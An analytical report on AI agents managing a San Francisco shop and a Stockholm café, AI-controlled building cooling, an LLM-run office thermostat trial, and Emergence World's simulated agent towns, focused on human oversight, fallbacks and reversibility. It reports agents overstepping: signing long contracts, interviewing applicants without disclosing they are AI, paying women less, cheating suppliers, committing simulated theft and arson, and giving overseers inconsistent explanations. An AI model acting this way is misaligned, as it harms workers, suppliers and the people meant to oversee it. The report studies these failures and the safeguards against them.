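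Mona obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, arranged internet and electricity, and opened accounts with wholesalers. It advertised jobs on LinkedIn and Indeed. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers itself.

The permits put a check on Mona that Luna mostly did not face in its work on the shop. An official who receives an application can refuse it or send it back, and has no obligation to the agent. A supply contract has no such outside check, because the supplier wants the sale. According to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*, Mona signed a three-year electricity contract.

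Whether the three-year electricity contract was a mistake depends on information that was not available to Mona when it signed. A long contract may offer a better price. But Mona's budget was a little over 21,000 dollars, and by mid-May, within a month of opening, it had spent most of that and taken about 5,700 dollars in sales. Almost all of the contract was still to run. If the café closed, Andon Labs would have to buy its way out, pass the contract to the next tenant or keep paying.

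The Oman Observer reports that a large screen in the café shows its revenue and bank balance in real time. Most businesses disclose less, but neither figure shows how many years remain on the electricity contract. To track that, the lab would need a list of the café's commitments and their end dates.

The café's daily errors were mostly in ordering, and the baristas caught them. Within the first week, Mona had ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were going off, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The staff began displaying its stranger purchases on a shelf that customers could see, which they named the Hall of Shame. The shelf served as a crude audit trail that Mona could not edit. Willison (2026), in *Our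 AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' own account of these orders and criticises the experiment for its effects on people outside it. Baristas and customers at least know that they are dealing with an experiment, but wholesalers and permit officers who spend time dealing with an agent's mistakes have not agreed to take part.

Sprudge, a coffee news site, reports that Mona sometimes ordered too much bread and at other times missed the bakery's deadline, so staff had to take sandwiches off the menu that day. Mona also often messaged employees outside their working hours, which is frowned on in Swedish workplaces. The café still passed a labour inspection, according to Fortune. Inspectors can check contracts and safety during a visit, but they are less likely to see messages sent to staff at night.

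Both agents lacked knowledge that the people around them had. Mona's model can explain what happens to an egg in a hot, closed oven, but nobody had told Mona to check each order against a list of the kitchen's equipment. In Project Vend, Anthropic improved results by making Claudius look up costs before quoting a price, and a similar procedure might have prevented the egg order. It would have helped less with the bread, because the agent had the information and still missed the deadline.

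### The dismissal, step by step

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee and that, as far as the company knew, no AI manager had done so before. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) dates the dismissal to July. Luna's instructions had not mentioned workplace rules. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* recounts that Luna wrote an employee handbook only after someone asked whether the store had any workplace rules. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after a warning could lead to fewer hours or dismissal.

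The employee joined six days after Luna wrote the handbook and was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna formally recorded six of these and let the other eleven pass. One Sunday, working alone, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late. In a published exchange, the employee promised to arrive at 10:45, and Luna replied that this was no problem because the first hour was always quiet. The employee clocked in at 11:08. The employee also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

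By then Luna had lost track of the handbook. But poor memory and poor records do not fully explain why nothing happened, because six recorded late arrivals within two months must include at least three within some 30-day period. The handbook counted only "unexcused" lateness, and Luna excused people whenever they wrote to it. Such a rule has little effect when the manager decides what is unexcused and answers every message with reassurance. Claudius similarly gave way to the customers who wrote to it in Project Vend, though in Luna's shop it was the staff who wrote most often.

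Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna found the rules and proposed a documented verbal warning because no earlier formal step was on file. It added that it was "ready to go further if you see cause I'm underweighting". Someone at the lab replied that there had already been formal conversations with the worker, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the whole record again, listed the lateness, the misuse of the card and the ignored instructions, and recommended dismissal. As an alternative, it offered a final written warning with two weeks to improve.

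People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), Luna said the news was best given in conversation, and therefore by a human. After the lab approved the dismissal, the employee, while still employed, messaged Luna that they were stepping out during a shift. Luna ordered them back at once, checked the front-door camera, saw an empty shop with its door open, and reported a "significant performance issue" to the Board.

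Luna could evidently be strict, and it acted within minutes when a message and a camera image showed it a problem. But the seventeen late arrivals were reported in separate messages over several weeks, and nothing in its working cycle prompted it to add them up. The monitoring software was little help because it compared Luna's conduct with Luna's own instructions, and Luna could forget the handbook without breaking any of them. A scheduled task, such as comparing the time clock with the handbook every Friday, would address the problem directly, though Andon Labs has not reported trying one. A newer model alone did not fix the problem. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee who had announced a half-hour delay opened the store 91 minutes late, and Luna logged this as "no issue".

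### Conflicting accounts of the warnings and the model

The Next Web writes that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months before Andon Labs stepped in. This does not fit the quoted logs, in which Luna finds no formal step on file and learns of the earlier conversations from the lab. It also does not fit the lab's own count, reported by TechFeed, of 27 unexcused late arrivals across the shop and the café with no warning from either agent. Most likely, people at Andon Labs had warned the employee and Luna either never knew or had no record of it. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* differs slightly from the log, saying that Luna first recommended a formal warning rather than a verbal one.

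If people did give the warnings, they had been managing the employee alongside the agent for some time, so the headline about an AI boss describes work that was partly theirs. The file Luna consulted would also have been incomplete. A manager that cannot see others' warnings may recommend too little action, as Luna did at first. It could as easily recommend too much if someone told it about a warning that was never given. Wall Street Journal reporters used invented board minutes in much this way.

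The sources also disagree about which model Luna ran on. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Andon Labs' announcement, which NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces, names Claude Opus 4.8. The lab chose the model and had no obvious reason to misstate it, so its version is more reliable. Luna's model changed more than once during the year, which may explain the discrepancy.

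### Who made the decision

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company as admitting, "We had to remind her to act." That reminder contributed much to the dismissal. Someone at the lab chose when to raise the matter, asked whether the worker was still a good fit, and supplied the fact that turned a verbal warning into a dismissal. The lab then reviewed Luna's answer. Luna usefully sorted through the record and weighed the options, but it was advising people who already had reasons to be dissatisfied. It had offered to go further if they saw cause, so its agreement is weak evidence of what it would have concluded if they had hinted that they wanted to keep the employee.

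Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner, and that nothing in the experiment suggests an AI would be more ruthless or worse for the worker. The evidence supports him on ruthlessness, but a manager can also treat an employee badly by being lenient. Someone who is told "no problem at all" after arriving late may reasonably believe it, and then has reason to feel cheated if dismissed for the number of those late arrivals. Leniency can also be unfair to colleagues who arrive on time, if nobody notices the difference.

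Workers' opinions of the AI manager vary widely. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires had worked at the shop since it opened and called it "the easiest job I've ever had", with a manager that was barely there. He considered the dismissed colleague unreliable and worried more about whether the store could make money. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes other workers who found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

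### Seven models and the same case

Andon Labs then replayed the case with seven AI models, three times each. TechFeed reports that four of them recommended dismissal in all three runs and that more capable models tended to do so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it, and the lab did not explain why. After someone on X predicted that the older GPT-4o would not dismiss anyone, the lab tested it too, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs. Critics had often accused GPT-4o of flattering its users, which might explain the result.

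Three runs are enough to suggest that the models differ, but too few to show how reliable any one of them is. A model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time has about a one in two chance of doing so in all three runs, which would make it look the same as a model that always does. A model that recommends it half the time has a one in eight chance of never doing so in three runs. Because the replays presented the case to the model, they also cannot show whether it would have opened the file without a prompt, which Luna had failed to do.

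The same exercise produced a more troubling result about hiring. Luna's preferred replacement for the dismissed worker had several warning signs in their application, including frequent job changes. All 21 replays recommended hiring this person, and the models interpreted the job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of the trouble with the last employee, 18 of the 21 recommended checking references first. Luna could not reach any of the referees but gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring, and 17 of the 21 replays agreed. The lab then required at least one confirmed reference. Luna could not get one, and the applicant was not hired.

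So changing the model would have made little difference to the hiring, but a rule stopped it. Like the supplier's price in Project Vend, the rule worked because it required a fact that the applicant's own account could not provide. Its timing also mattered, because turning away an applicant costs a trial shift's pay, whereas Andon Labs had just lost weeks of opening hours and gone through a formal process to remove an unsuitable employee.

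### Andon Labs as the legal employer

Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone its AI agent, Luna, hires at Andon Market. It guarantees their pay, and they have the usual legal protections. Fortune reports that the company said in its launch post that nobody's livelihood depended on an AI's judgment alone, and added "For now".

The arrangement makes the company accountable to its workers. They can take complaints about pay, hours or dismissal to the company, which cannot blame the software. The guarantee also means that staff get paid even if Luna runs the shop badly and misspends the rent money. It does not protect their jobs, as the dismissal showed. The safeguard for those is the human review.

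The strength of that review is harder to judge. Petersson told Business Insider that the lab would have grounds to intervene if Luna made an unlawful or unethical decision. He saw no such grounds here, because the store had a clear policy and the employee's record justified the dismissal. A reviewer who applies only that standard will let through many unwise decisions. In practice, Andon Labs went further by starting the inquiry and correcting the file. Its reviewers also met the requirements for meaningful control, because they knew the employee, had time to read the record and could have rejected the decision. A chain of 500 shops might keep the same form of review but give each case two minutes. The legal rights that some workers in Europe and California have against automated dismissal would then matter much more. The Next Web similarly predicts that the hard questions about liability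 will arise once no human is overseeing the agent.

### Which acts the lab could reverse

The table lists the main actions in both businesses. The last column describes what is usually needed to reverse each one, though the terms of a particular contract could make this easier or harder.

| Act | Who decided | Class | What reversal takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, opening hours, handbook rules | Luna | Reversible | Restoring the earlier version |
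| Three-year shop lease | Andon Labs | Compensable | A new tenant, a settlement with the landlord, or the remaining rent |
| Three-year electricity contract | Mona | Compensable | A cancellation fee or a transfer |
| 1,000 toilet seat covers | Luna | Compensable | Returning or reselling them, probably at a loss |
| Lower pay for the women hired | Luna | Compensable | Back pay and a new rate |
| Dismissal | Luna recommended, Andon Labs decided | Partly compensable | Offering the job back with lost wages |
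| Surplus bread | Mona | Irreversible once stale | Nothing beyond a refund, if the bakery agrees |
| Interviews without disclosure | Luna | Irreversible | Telling applicants afterwards, which does not give them the choice they lacked |
| Hours when the shop stayed shut | The late employee, with Luna's consent | Irreversible | Nothing |

An act's cost does not reliably predict its place in the table. The lease is by far the most expensive item, yet a settlement could still end it. An interview costs nothing, so a spending limit would not have alerted anyone that Luna wasn't telling applicants it was an AI. To catch such acts in advance, an owner would have to list them by type, such as every contract longer than a year and every first contact with a job applicant.

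The dismissal was the only serious act that waited for a person, and by then the delay did little harm. If Luna had been able to dismiss the employee alone, it still could not have acted on the earlier warnings, because it did not know about them. It would also have relied on a record that left out eleven of the seventeen late arrivals.

### The shop's money

In April, Luna predicted that it would turn a profit within three months, but the founders said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that this was unlikely. The founders were right. NDTV, citing a report in Time, gives the shop's bank balance as 100,000 dollars in March and 61,186 dollars five months later. The Hustle reports that the shop is down by 62,000 dollars, but that figure appears to be the remaining balance, not the loss, since LobsterBlog also gives the balance as 61,186 dollars.

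On the better figure, the shop lost $38,814 in five months, or about $7,760 a month. Five months' rent is $37,500. If the rent comes out of Luna's account, sales must have covered nearly everything else, including the fit-out, opening stock and wages. That would be a respectable result for a new shop that sometimes could not take payment. If Andon Labs pays the rent or the guaranteed wages from another account, the balance leaves out most of the loss. Either way, at this rate the remaining money would run out around April 2027, when a three-year lease signed around the opening would still have about two years left.

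Curiosity also accounts for some of the sales. Luna acknowledged in a post that novelty brings people in once and that quality has to bring them back. In Stockholm, Euronews (2026) found that the café appealed to many customers as a way to see how AI might change everyday work. A tenth AI-managed café would not have this advantage, so the first café's takings are a generous estimate of what the agents can earn. Andon Labs' earlier vending agents did no better, and the company's safety report of August 2025 said that none had made a meaningful profit despite regular intervention from its staff.

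### Publicity and the value of the records

Nearly everything known about the inside of these businesses comes from Andon Labs, which owns them and benefits from attention. Andon Market's website advertises that the shop has appeared on the front page of the New York Times. The claim to the first dismissal by an AI boss was bound to attract coverage, and it supports Petersson's view that AI systems will one day employ people. Andon Labs' business is finding out how agents fail, so entertaining failures suit it nearly as well as successes. Its blog posts are more likely to report unusual problems, such as eggs that might explode, than routine work, such as a month of correct milk orders.

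The published material is nevertheless better than most evidence about automated management. An ordinary retailer would not normally release a manager's messages with an employee it had dismissed, or rerun the decision with rival software. Many of the details also weaken the company's own headline, including that Luna forgot the handbook, missed most of the late arrivals and first proposed only a verbal warning. A company interested only in proving that AI can manage people would have left these out. Outsiders have confirmed parts of the account. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires described the same absent manager that appears in the logs, and the two doctors found a failure at the counter that would have been hard to see from the lab.

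The records are weakest on the work of the people behind the agents. Andon Labs had ten employees when the café opened. Stamm handled physical tasks for Luna, others answered alerts and approved purchases, and somebody apparently warned an employee whom the agent kept forgiving. The shop's bank balance does not account for the hours they spent on this. A retailer deciding whether to copy the arrangement would need to know those hours, because the agent is supposed to save the salary of a human shop manager.

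## Automatic control of cooling and heating in real buildings

Cooling a building is a much narrower job than running a shop, and companies have been delegating it to AI for longer. In July 2016, Google (2016) announced that machine learning from its AI laboratory DeepMind had cut the energy its data centres used for cooling by up to 40%. At that stage, the software only recommended settings for fans and other equipment, and the data-centre managers decided whether to apply them.

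Two years later Google removed that step. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the algorithm was managing the cooling at several data centres by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) credits the operators with the idea. They had learned some useful practices from the AI's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

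Gamble and Gao report that the plants were 12% more efficient than their historical average when direct control began, and about 30% more efficient nine months later. Google had confined the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. How much it gave up is unclear, because the 40% figure from 2016 was a maximum and the 30% is an average. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) repeats a criticism that the 2016 figure lacked peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes that figure as still the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such percentages are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

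### One control cycle

Google's system repeats the same steps every five minutes. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system for ordinary buildings in much more detail. That system ran chiller plants, which cool water and pump it around a building to cool the air.

Each cycle begins with sensor readings. Google's version takes them from thousands of sensors, while Luo and colleagues used 50 of the 176 available measurements. The software then lists up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as the water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps to run, leaving out any that break fixed limits on the settings themselves. For each combination, neural networks predict how much energy the plant will use over the next 15 minutes and how high or low certain readings will go.

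Next, the software removes combinations that could push a reading past its limit. It has ten neural networks, which start from different random values and see the training data in a different order. If their predictions differ widely, the software has little basis for confidence. It therefore keeps a combination only if

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C), and the networks predict an average of 44.4°F for each of two combinations, with standard deviations of 0.3°F and 0.9°F. Adding the standard deviation to the average gives 44.7°F for the first combination, which is kept, and 45.3°F for the second, which is rejected because it exceeds the limit.

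From the combinations that remain, the software usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement between the networks. About one time in twenty, it instead favours a promising combination whose predicted energy use is uncertain, to collect data on it. The building's managers have therefore delegated a small amount of experimentation as well as control, but only among combinations that passed the filter.

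The software sends its choice to the building, where the local control system checks it against separate rules before carrying it out. Five minutes later, new readings arrive and the cycle starts again.

### Operating limits, fallback and override

The uncertainty estimate is one of eight safeguards that Gamble and Gao list. It can fail because ten networks trained on the same readings can all make the same mistake. If a sensor has been stuck for a month, they may all give nearly the same wrong answer. Claudius and Seymour Cash, the agents in Project Vend, probably missed the same problems for a similar reason.

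The second safeguard is two-layer verification. The cloud software checks each action against limits written by the data-centre operators, and the local system checks it against its own list. Neither check depends on the networks agreeing. Both only compare numbers with limits, so nobody can get an exception through persuasion, the way reporters did with Seymour Cash, but a wasteful setting within the limits will still pass.

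Other safeguards deal with errors that get through. Google continuously monitors the plant for breaches, and any breach automatically moves the system to a neutral state. This happens gradually because a sudden change in settings could disturb the cooling. The cloud software and the site stay in constant communication, since a controller working from old readings could make things worse. If the AI has to stop, the rules that ran the plant before take over. Operators can also override any action or leave AI control at any time. They have little reason to hesitate because the old rules keep the building cool, whereas Andon Market had no fallback when its agent was offline.

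Luo and colleagues made it harder to start the AI than to stop it. The ordinary rules controlled the plant by default, and the AI's recommendations had no effect until an operator flipped a switch. AI control ended automatically if the software broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. Either the research team or Trane Technologies, which supplied the building management system, could also end it manually if uncomfortable with a recommendation. In that case, Trane had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume, so the AI could not restart unnoticed after a fault.

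Google has published less about how the safeguards perform. Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators intervened or the fallback took over, so readers have only the company's word that the system runs safely.

### Live trials in two buildings

The trials by Luo and colleagues provide better evidence. One took place at a university, where a single chiller plant served several buildings, and the other at a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each lasted three months. The AI and Trane's rules controlled the plant on alternate days, so that both had similar weather and occupancy. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the effects of the previous controller might linger, and compared only hours with a similar outdoor temperature and cooling load.

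On this comparison, the AI used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex. Trane's rules were a demanding baseline, because engineers had tuned them while preparing the sites. However, the season probably favoured the AI. The trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and the AI saved most in cool weather and when demand was low. The saving might be smaller over a full year with a hot summer.

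Both controllers kept temperature and other readings within the limits about equally often, so Luo and colleagues conclude that occupants were as comfortable as before. That inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the building managers chose the right limits.

Writing down the limits was one of the hardest parts of the work. Managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list them all in advance. The final list had 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the readings. Some conflicted and left the AI with no permissible action, so the plant went back to the ordinary rules. Others were too strict. The team found these by comparing the AI's decisions with those of Trane's rules, which sometimes took actions the AI was not allowed to take. This comparison was possible only because a second, well-understood controller was available for the same job.

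The prediction model also had a fault that its ordinary accuracy score did not reveal. Trane's rules had kept many settings constant for months, so the historical data showed little about the effect of changing them. The early model predicted energy use well from the weather and the load, but its predictions did not depend on the settings, so it was useless for choosing them. To find such faults, the team wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. One checked that the model predicted higher energy use when two chillers ran at low demand than when one did. They eventually trained the model only on data from the AI's own control, even though they had about ten times as much from the old rules. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers still rarely connect the accuracy of such predictions with the energy saved.

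Some sensors also got stuck, jumped suddenly or reported in the wrong units, and others drifted over months. The AI adapted to one such error. A chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe, so the AI set the chiller to 47°F and got water at 45°F, the permitted maximum. This saved energy and was safe as long as the main sensor was right. If that sensor had drifted instead, the AI would have followed it past the true limit, and the monitoring would have recorded no breach.

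### Deployments and measurements since then

Reinforcement learning is a method in which software uses the measured results of earlier choices to improve later ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the two trials as field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. The survey does not count Google's data-centre system as an example unless a primary source confirms it. Luo and colleagues come close to confirming it, since most of them work at Google or DeepMind and they describe their core algorithm as similar to the data-centre one.

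Newer results also show savings, though the amounts vary widely. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues that reported savings of 14–21% from reinforcement learning in a working data centre. *Smarter Buildings, Smarter Savings*, a 2026 conference paper by Volent and Vangilder, summarises a pilot by California's CalNEXT programme in two buildings. The pilot alternated between periods with and without software that estimated which rooms were in use and adjusted the airflow to each. The estimated saving was 9% of annual electricity at a small office. The paper gives 38% for a university building, but its consumption figures, 108,124 kilowatt-hours before and 68,859 after, work out to a saving of 36%.

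These savings came from new sensors and motorised dampers as well as from software, so they don't isolate the effect of the AI. The small office saved only 443 kilowatt-hours a year, which would be worth about 133 dollars at 30 cents each. To achieve this, the pilot had to divide the building into nine zones, each with its own sensors and airflow controls. Volent and Vangilder also report savings of 15% on electricity and 35% on gas at another university building, but caution that nobody has independently verified these figures, which come from the supplier, KenergyAI.

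Volent and Vangilder wrongly treat the trials by Luo and colleagues as a data-centre pilot, and describe them as "proving the AI can learn any structure". Trials in two buildings cannot prove that. Luo and colleagues spent months on limits, sensors and tests at these sites, and they call for ways to reduce the engineering work at each new one.

### An office in Yokohama

Those controllers learned from data about particular buildings. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) tried something closer to the agents that run shops. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, a written description of an office and asked it to choose the temperature settings. The researchers work at Mitsubishi Electric, which makes air conditioners, and at the Matsuo Institute in Tokyo.

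The office was a single room of 322 square metres with seven heating and cooling units, and an average of 18.6 people worked there each day. The experiment ran from 15 January to 9 February and from 26 February to 8 March 2024. Every two hours between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., GPT-4 received the indoor and outdoor temperatures, an estimate of each unit's power use, and workers' ratings of how warm they felt, from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). It also received its earlier settings and their results. In one version, a second model described a map showing where people were sitting and which areas were warm.

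In a preliminary test, Sawada and colleagues gave GPT-4 four imaginary rooms to cool to 22°C, and it called for more cooling in a room at 19°C than in one at 23°C. Only about 30% of its answers in such trials ranked the rooms consistently. In the real office, they therefore ran the model ten times for each decision and used its most frequent answer. They also gave it a permitted range, for example 18°C to 26°C.

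People then checked the settings and entered them by hand, so they had a chance to catch any mistake before it took effect. The paper describes an AI that sets the temperature autonomously, but this was prior approval. The trial therefore shows how good GPT-4's suggestions were but gives little evidence of how it would have performed alone.

Electricity use was 47.92% lower with GPT-4 alone than with automatic operation at a constant 23°C, and 34.97% lower when GPT-4 also had the description of the map. Comfort ratings improved by about 26% in both versions. The electricity saving was still large in a regression that controlled for outdoor temperature and the number of people present. The model cost at most $3.62 a day to run.

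The size of the saving depends heavily on the baseline. Trane's rules in the earlier trials were well tuned, whereas the Yokohama office held one temperature all day. GPT-4 often chose about 20°C and switched units off when people said they were comfortable. A timer and a lower thermostat setting might have achieved much of this, but Sawada and colleagues did not test that. They cite an earlier trial in which Blum and colleagues cut an office building's heating and cooling energy by 40% over two months using model predictive control, which plans ahead with a physical model of the building. A language model may be cheaper to set up, but the Yokohama trial does not show that it saves more.

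The comfort result also needs some caution. At least some of the people giving ratings were colleagues of Sawada and Mizuno, whose whole department at Mitsubishi is thanked in the paper for taking part. Ratings were scarce in the early morning and in areas where few people sat. Without the map, GPT-4 sometimes switched off the heating over people who had not sent a rating, because nothing else in its instructions showed that they were there. Some of the extra saving in that version may have come from leaving these people cold, and their discomfort would not appear in the ratings.

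Sawada and colleagues later asked three newer models to give a mathematical formula justifying their settings for one of the days. All three chose the same temperatures, but each gave a different formula. One gave priority to saving power and the other two to comfort. An overseer who read only one of these explanations might think it showed why the software had chosen those settings, when other explanations fitted them too.

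Language models have also made many mistakes on similar tasks in tests without live control. He and Jazizadeh (2025), in *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings*, gave an agent 120 requests using data from real homes. It was right on 86% of device-control tasks, 74% of scheduling tasks and 49% of cost estimates. A permitted temperature range would stop dangerous device-control errors, but not errors such as heating the wrong room.

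### Effects that outlast a setting

Anyone can return a thermostat to its previous setting in seconds, but the room takes longer to return to its previous temperature. Sawada and colleagues chose a two-hour cycle because the air, walls and furniture of the Yokohama office were slow to warm up and cool down. Someone who reports being cold at ten o'clock may still be cold at noon, and later changes can't undo that discomfort. This harm is minor in most offices, but it could be serious for a patient in a clinic like the one in the second building Luo and colleagues studied.

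Wear on equipment is harder to notice because it builds up over many small actions. Switching a chiller off and on can save energy each time but shorten the machine's life, and a controller that minimises energy over the next 15 minutes does not account for that wear. Luo and colleagues therefore allowed each chiller to switch on and off no more than once every two hours. This limit also makes mistakes slower to correct. If the software turns off a chiller just before a crowd arrives, the chiller may have to stay off for most of the two hours. The team used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run because their model could not reliably predict two hours ahead.

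Operators can also lose the skill to run a plant without the AI, and neither Google's account nor the trials measured this. Someone has to update the fallback rules as equipment ages and the building's use changes, and engineers who rarely use those rules get less practice at updating them. People also tend to pay less attention when they monitor a reliable system. After five years of AI control, a company could find that its override works but returns control to outdated rules and to staff who have never run the building in a heatwave and would need months of retraining. The trials happened to prevent this because the old rules ran the plant every second day. A building owner could get some of the same benefit by scheduling regular days without the AI, though this would give up some energy savings.

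### How far the method carries over

Energy use can be metered and everyone agrees that less is better, but it was a safe target only because people had expressed everything else they cared about as 83 limits. The agents in Vending-Bench 2 also optimised a single number, but without comparable limits, and they cheated suppliers. An owner could add rules against this, but checking automatically whether an agent has misled a supplier is much harder than checking a water temperature. In Yokohama, even the measurement of comfort, a fairly simple human aim, depended on who remembered to send a rating.

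Fast feedback matters for both learning and testing. A plant that reports every five minutes produces almost 300 examples a day, while a three-year electricity contract produces one example in three years. The alternate-day comparison would not work for such contracts, because a contract that an agent signs on Monday still binds a human manager who takes over on Tuesday. In a chiller plant, two hours are enough to clear most of one controller's influence.

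The fallback is probably the hardest part to copy. Trane's rules had been running the buildings before the AI arrived and could resume immediately. Andon Market's agent opened the shop in an empty room, so the shop had no earlier system to return to. The owner of a new business could write fallback rules, but they would cover only daily operations. A paper price list, for example, would let the shop keep selling, but it wouldn't cancel a bad order or settle a dispute with an employee.

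Some of a shop manager's work resembles controlling a cooling system. Every evening, a café can count how much milk it sold and how much it threw away, and repeating last week's order is a tolerable fallback. An agent could safely place such orders up to a maximum quantity, with a separate program checking each one first.

Choosing premises or staff has none of these advantages. Even within cooling, Luo and colleagues kept the AI from making a decision with slow effects, the order in which the plant's chillers switched on and off, because it would have had to predict weeks ahead. The order could be changed only every few weeks and had to share the running time among the machines. The team excluded this decision even though it had clear rules, good sensors and experienced engineers to supervise it.

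## Emergence World: simulated towns governed by AI agents

At the cooling plants and Andon Labs' two businesses, people outside the system could overrule it. In a 2026 experiment, the software company Emergence AI let AI agents run simulated towns and change the laws. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns that each ran for 15 days with ten agents as the only residents. Four towns used a single model each: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The agents in the fifth ran on a mix of all four.

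### Life in a town

Each town had more than 40 locations, including a library and a police station, and used New York's weather and real news. The agents acted through more than 120 tools, many of which worked only in certain locations. For example, an agent could vote only at the town hall, and the program enforced this regardless of what the agent said.

Resources were scarce. Each agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if its energy reached zero. Agents recharged by spending "compute credits". Each agent started with three and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. Agents could also give credits away or steal them.

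The laws banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents had working tools for punching, stealing and setting buildings on fire. Agents had to maintain an influence score, and their instructions listed punching as one way to raise it, while noting that physical violence was criminal. The resident with the role of conflict mediator was instructed to create conflict. The arson tool's description reserved it for characters driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos". Every town had the same instructions, so the instructions alone do not explain why the towns turned out differently. But the crime counts partly measure how readily a model plays a part in a drama, so they are a poor guide to how often it would misbehave in an office.

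### From proposal to law

Any resident at the town hall could submit a proposal. An administrative agent, a language model invisible to residents, checked it for clarity and duplication and could ask the proposer to explain it. Residents then voted, and the proposal needed the support of 70% of all residents. The proposer counted as a yes, so in a full town of ten, six of the other nine had to agree. If the proposal passed, the administrative agent carried it out, which could mean amending the constitution, changing the simulation's settings, adding a tool, or creating or removing a resident.

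A new tool needed a vote and an inspection of its code by another agent, who looked for bugs and security problems. Only two new tools were added across the five towns. Removing a resident needed only a vote. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post about the experiment, reports that an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. According to ThePrint, which cites The Guardian, other agents had drafted an "agent removal act" because they were worried by the behaviour of Mira and its partner, Flora. The pair had decided to burn down the town hall and other buildings. The removal probably happened in the mixed town, since the Claude and Gemini towns kept all ten residents. A larger majority or a waiting period for removals would have given the residents time to reconsider.

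The administrator could also fail to carry out a decision. The mixed town's residents proposed creating a new agent, Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors relied on this record, which nobody had compared with the list of residents. They spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival, and two of them published a welcome letter.

### What the residents could undo

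Akkil and colleagues describe the results of votes as irreversible, but residents could reverse some of them. The constitution allows revisions, so a later vote can repeal an article. Repeal also needs 70%, so in a town of ten, any four residents can keep an article in force. Residents could also vote out a newly created agent and return redistributed credits that nobody had spent. A burning building reopened after four hours. The paper describes no way to withdraw a tool or to restore a removed resident with its memories, though residents could create a new agent with the same name.

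Nobody outside the town had a formal veto. Emergence AI's staff could presumably have stopped the servers, but the project was meant to test whether agents could make and enforce laws "without external authority", in the words of its code repository, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*. Akkil and colleagues argue that continuous human oversight would slow agents down to human speed. This is a fair objection to checking all 70,489 actions the five towns produced, but a weak one to checking proposals. The Claude town voted on 58 proposals in 15 days, fewer than four a day, so a person could have read them all and blocked any removal.

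The harm in the Grok town came from individual acts, so a veto over proposals would not have saved it. Two residents were punching each other within hours of the start, and another stole credits a little over an hour later. Akkil and colleagues suggest that data from the first week could give early warning of a town's outcome, but everyone in this town was dead within four days.

They put more weight on technical barriers that block a forbidden act whatever the agent concludes, like the fixed limits on chiller settings. Emergence AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, as it presents itself as a supplier of such barriers in *Building the verified control layer enterprise infrastructure depends on*. The reasoning is still sound, because residents without an arson tool could not have burned anything down. But the experiment left the tool in place, so it did not test such barriers.

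### How the five towns fared

Akkil and colleagues show crimes on a chart but don't print most of the totals, so the table's figures for Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini come from Emergence AI's post. Crimes here are completed punches, thefts and arson.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour |
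| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 237 | Most votes of any town, near or below 55% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | Few proposals, high approval |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | No votes |

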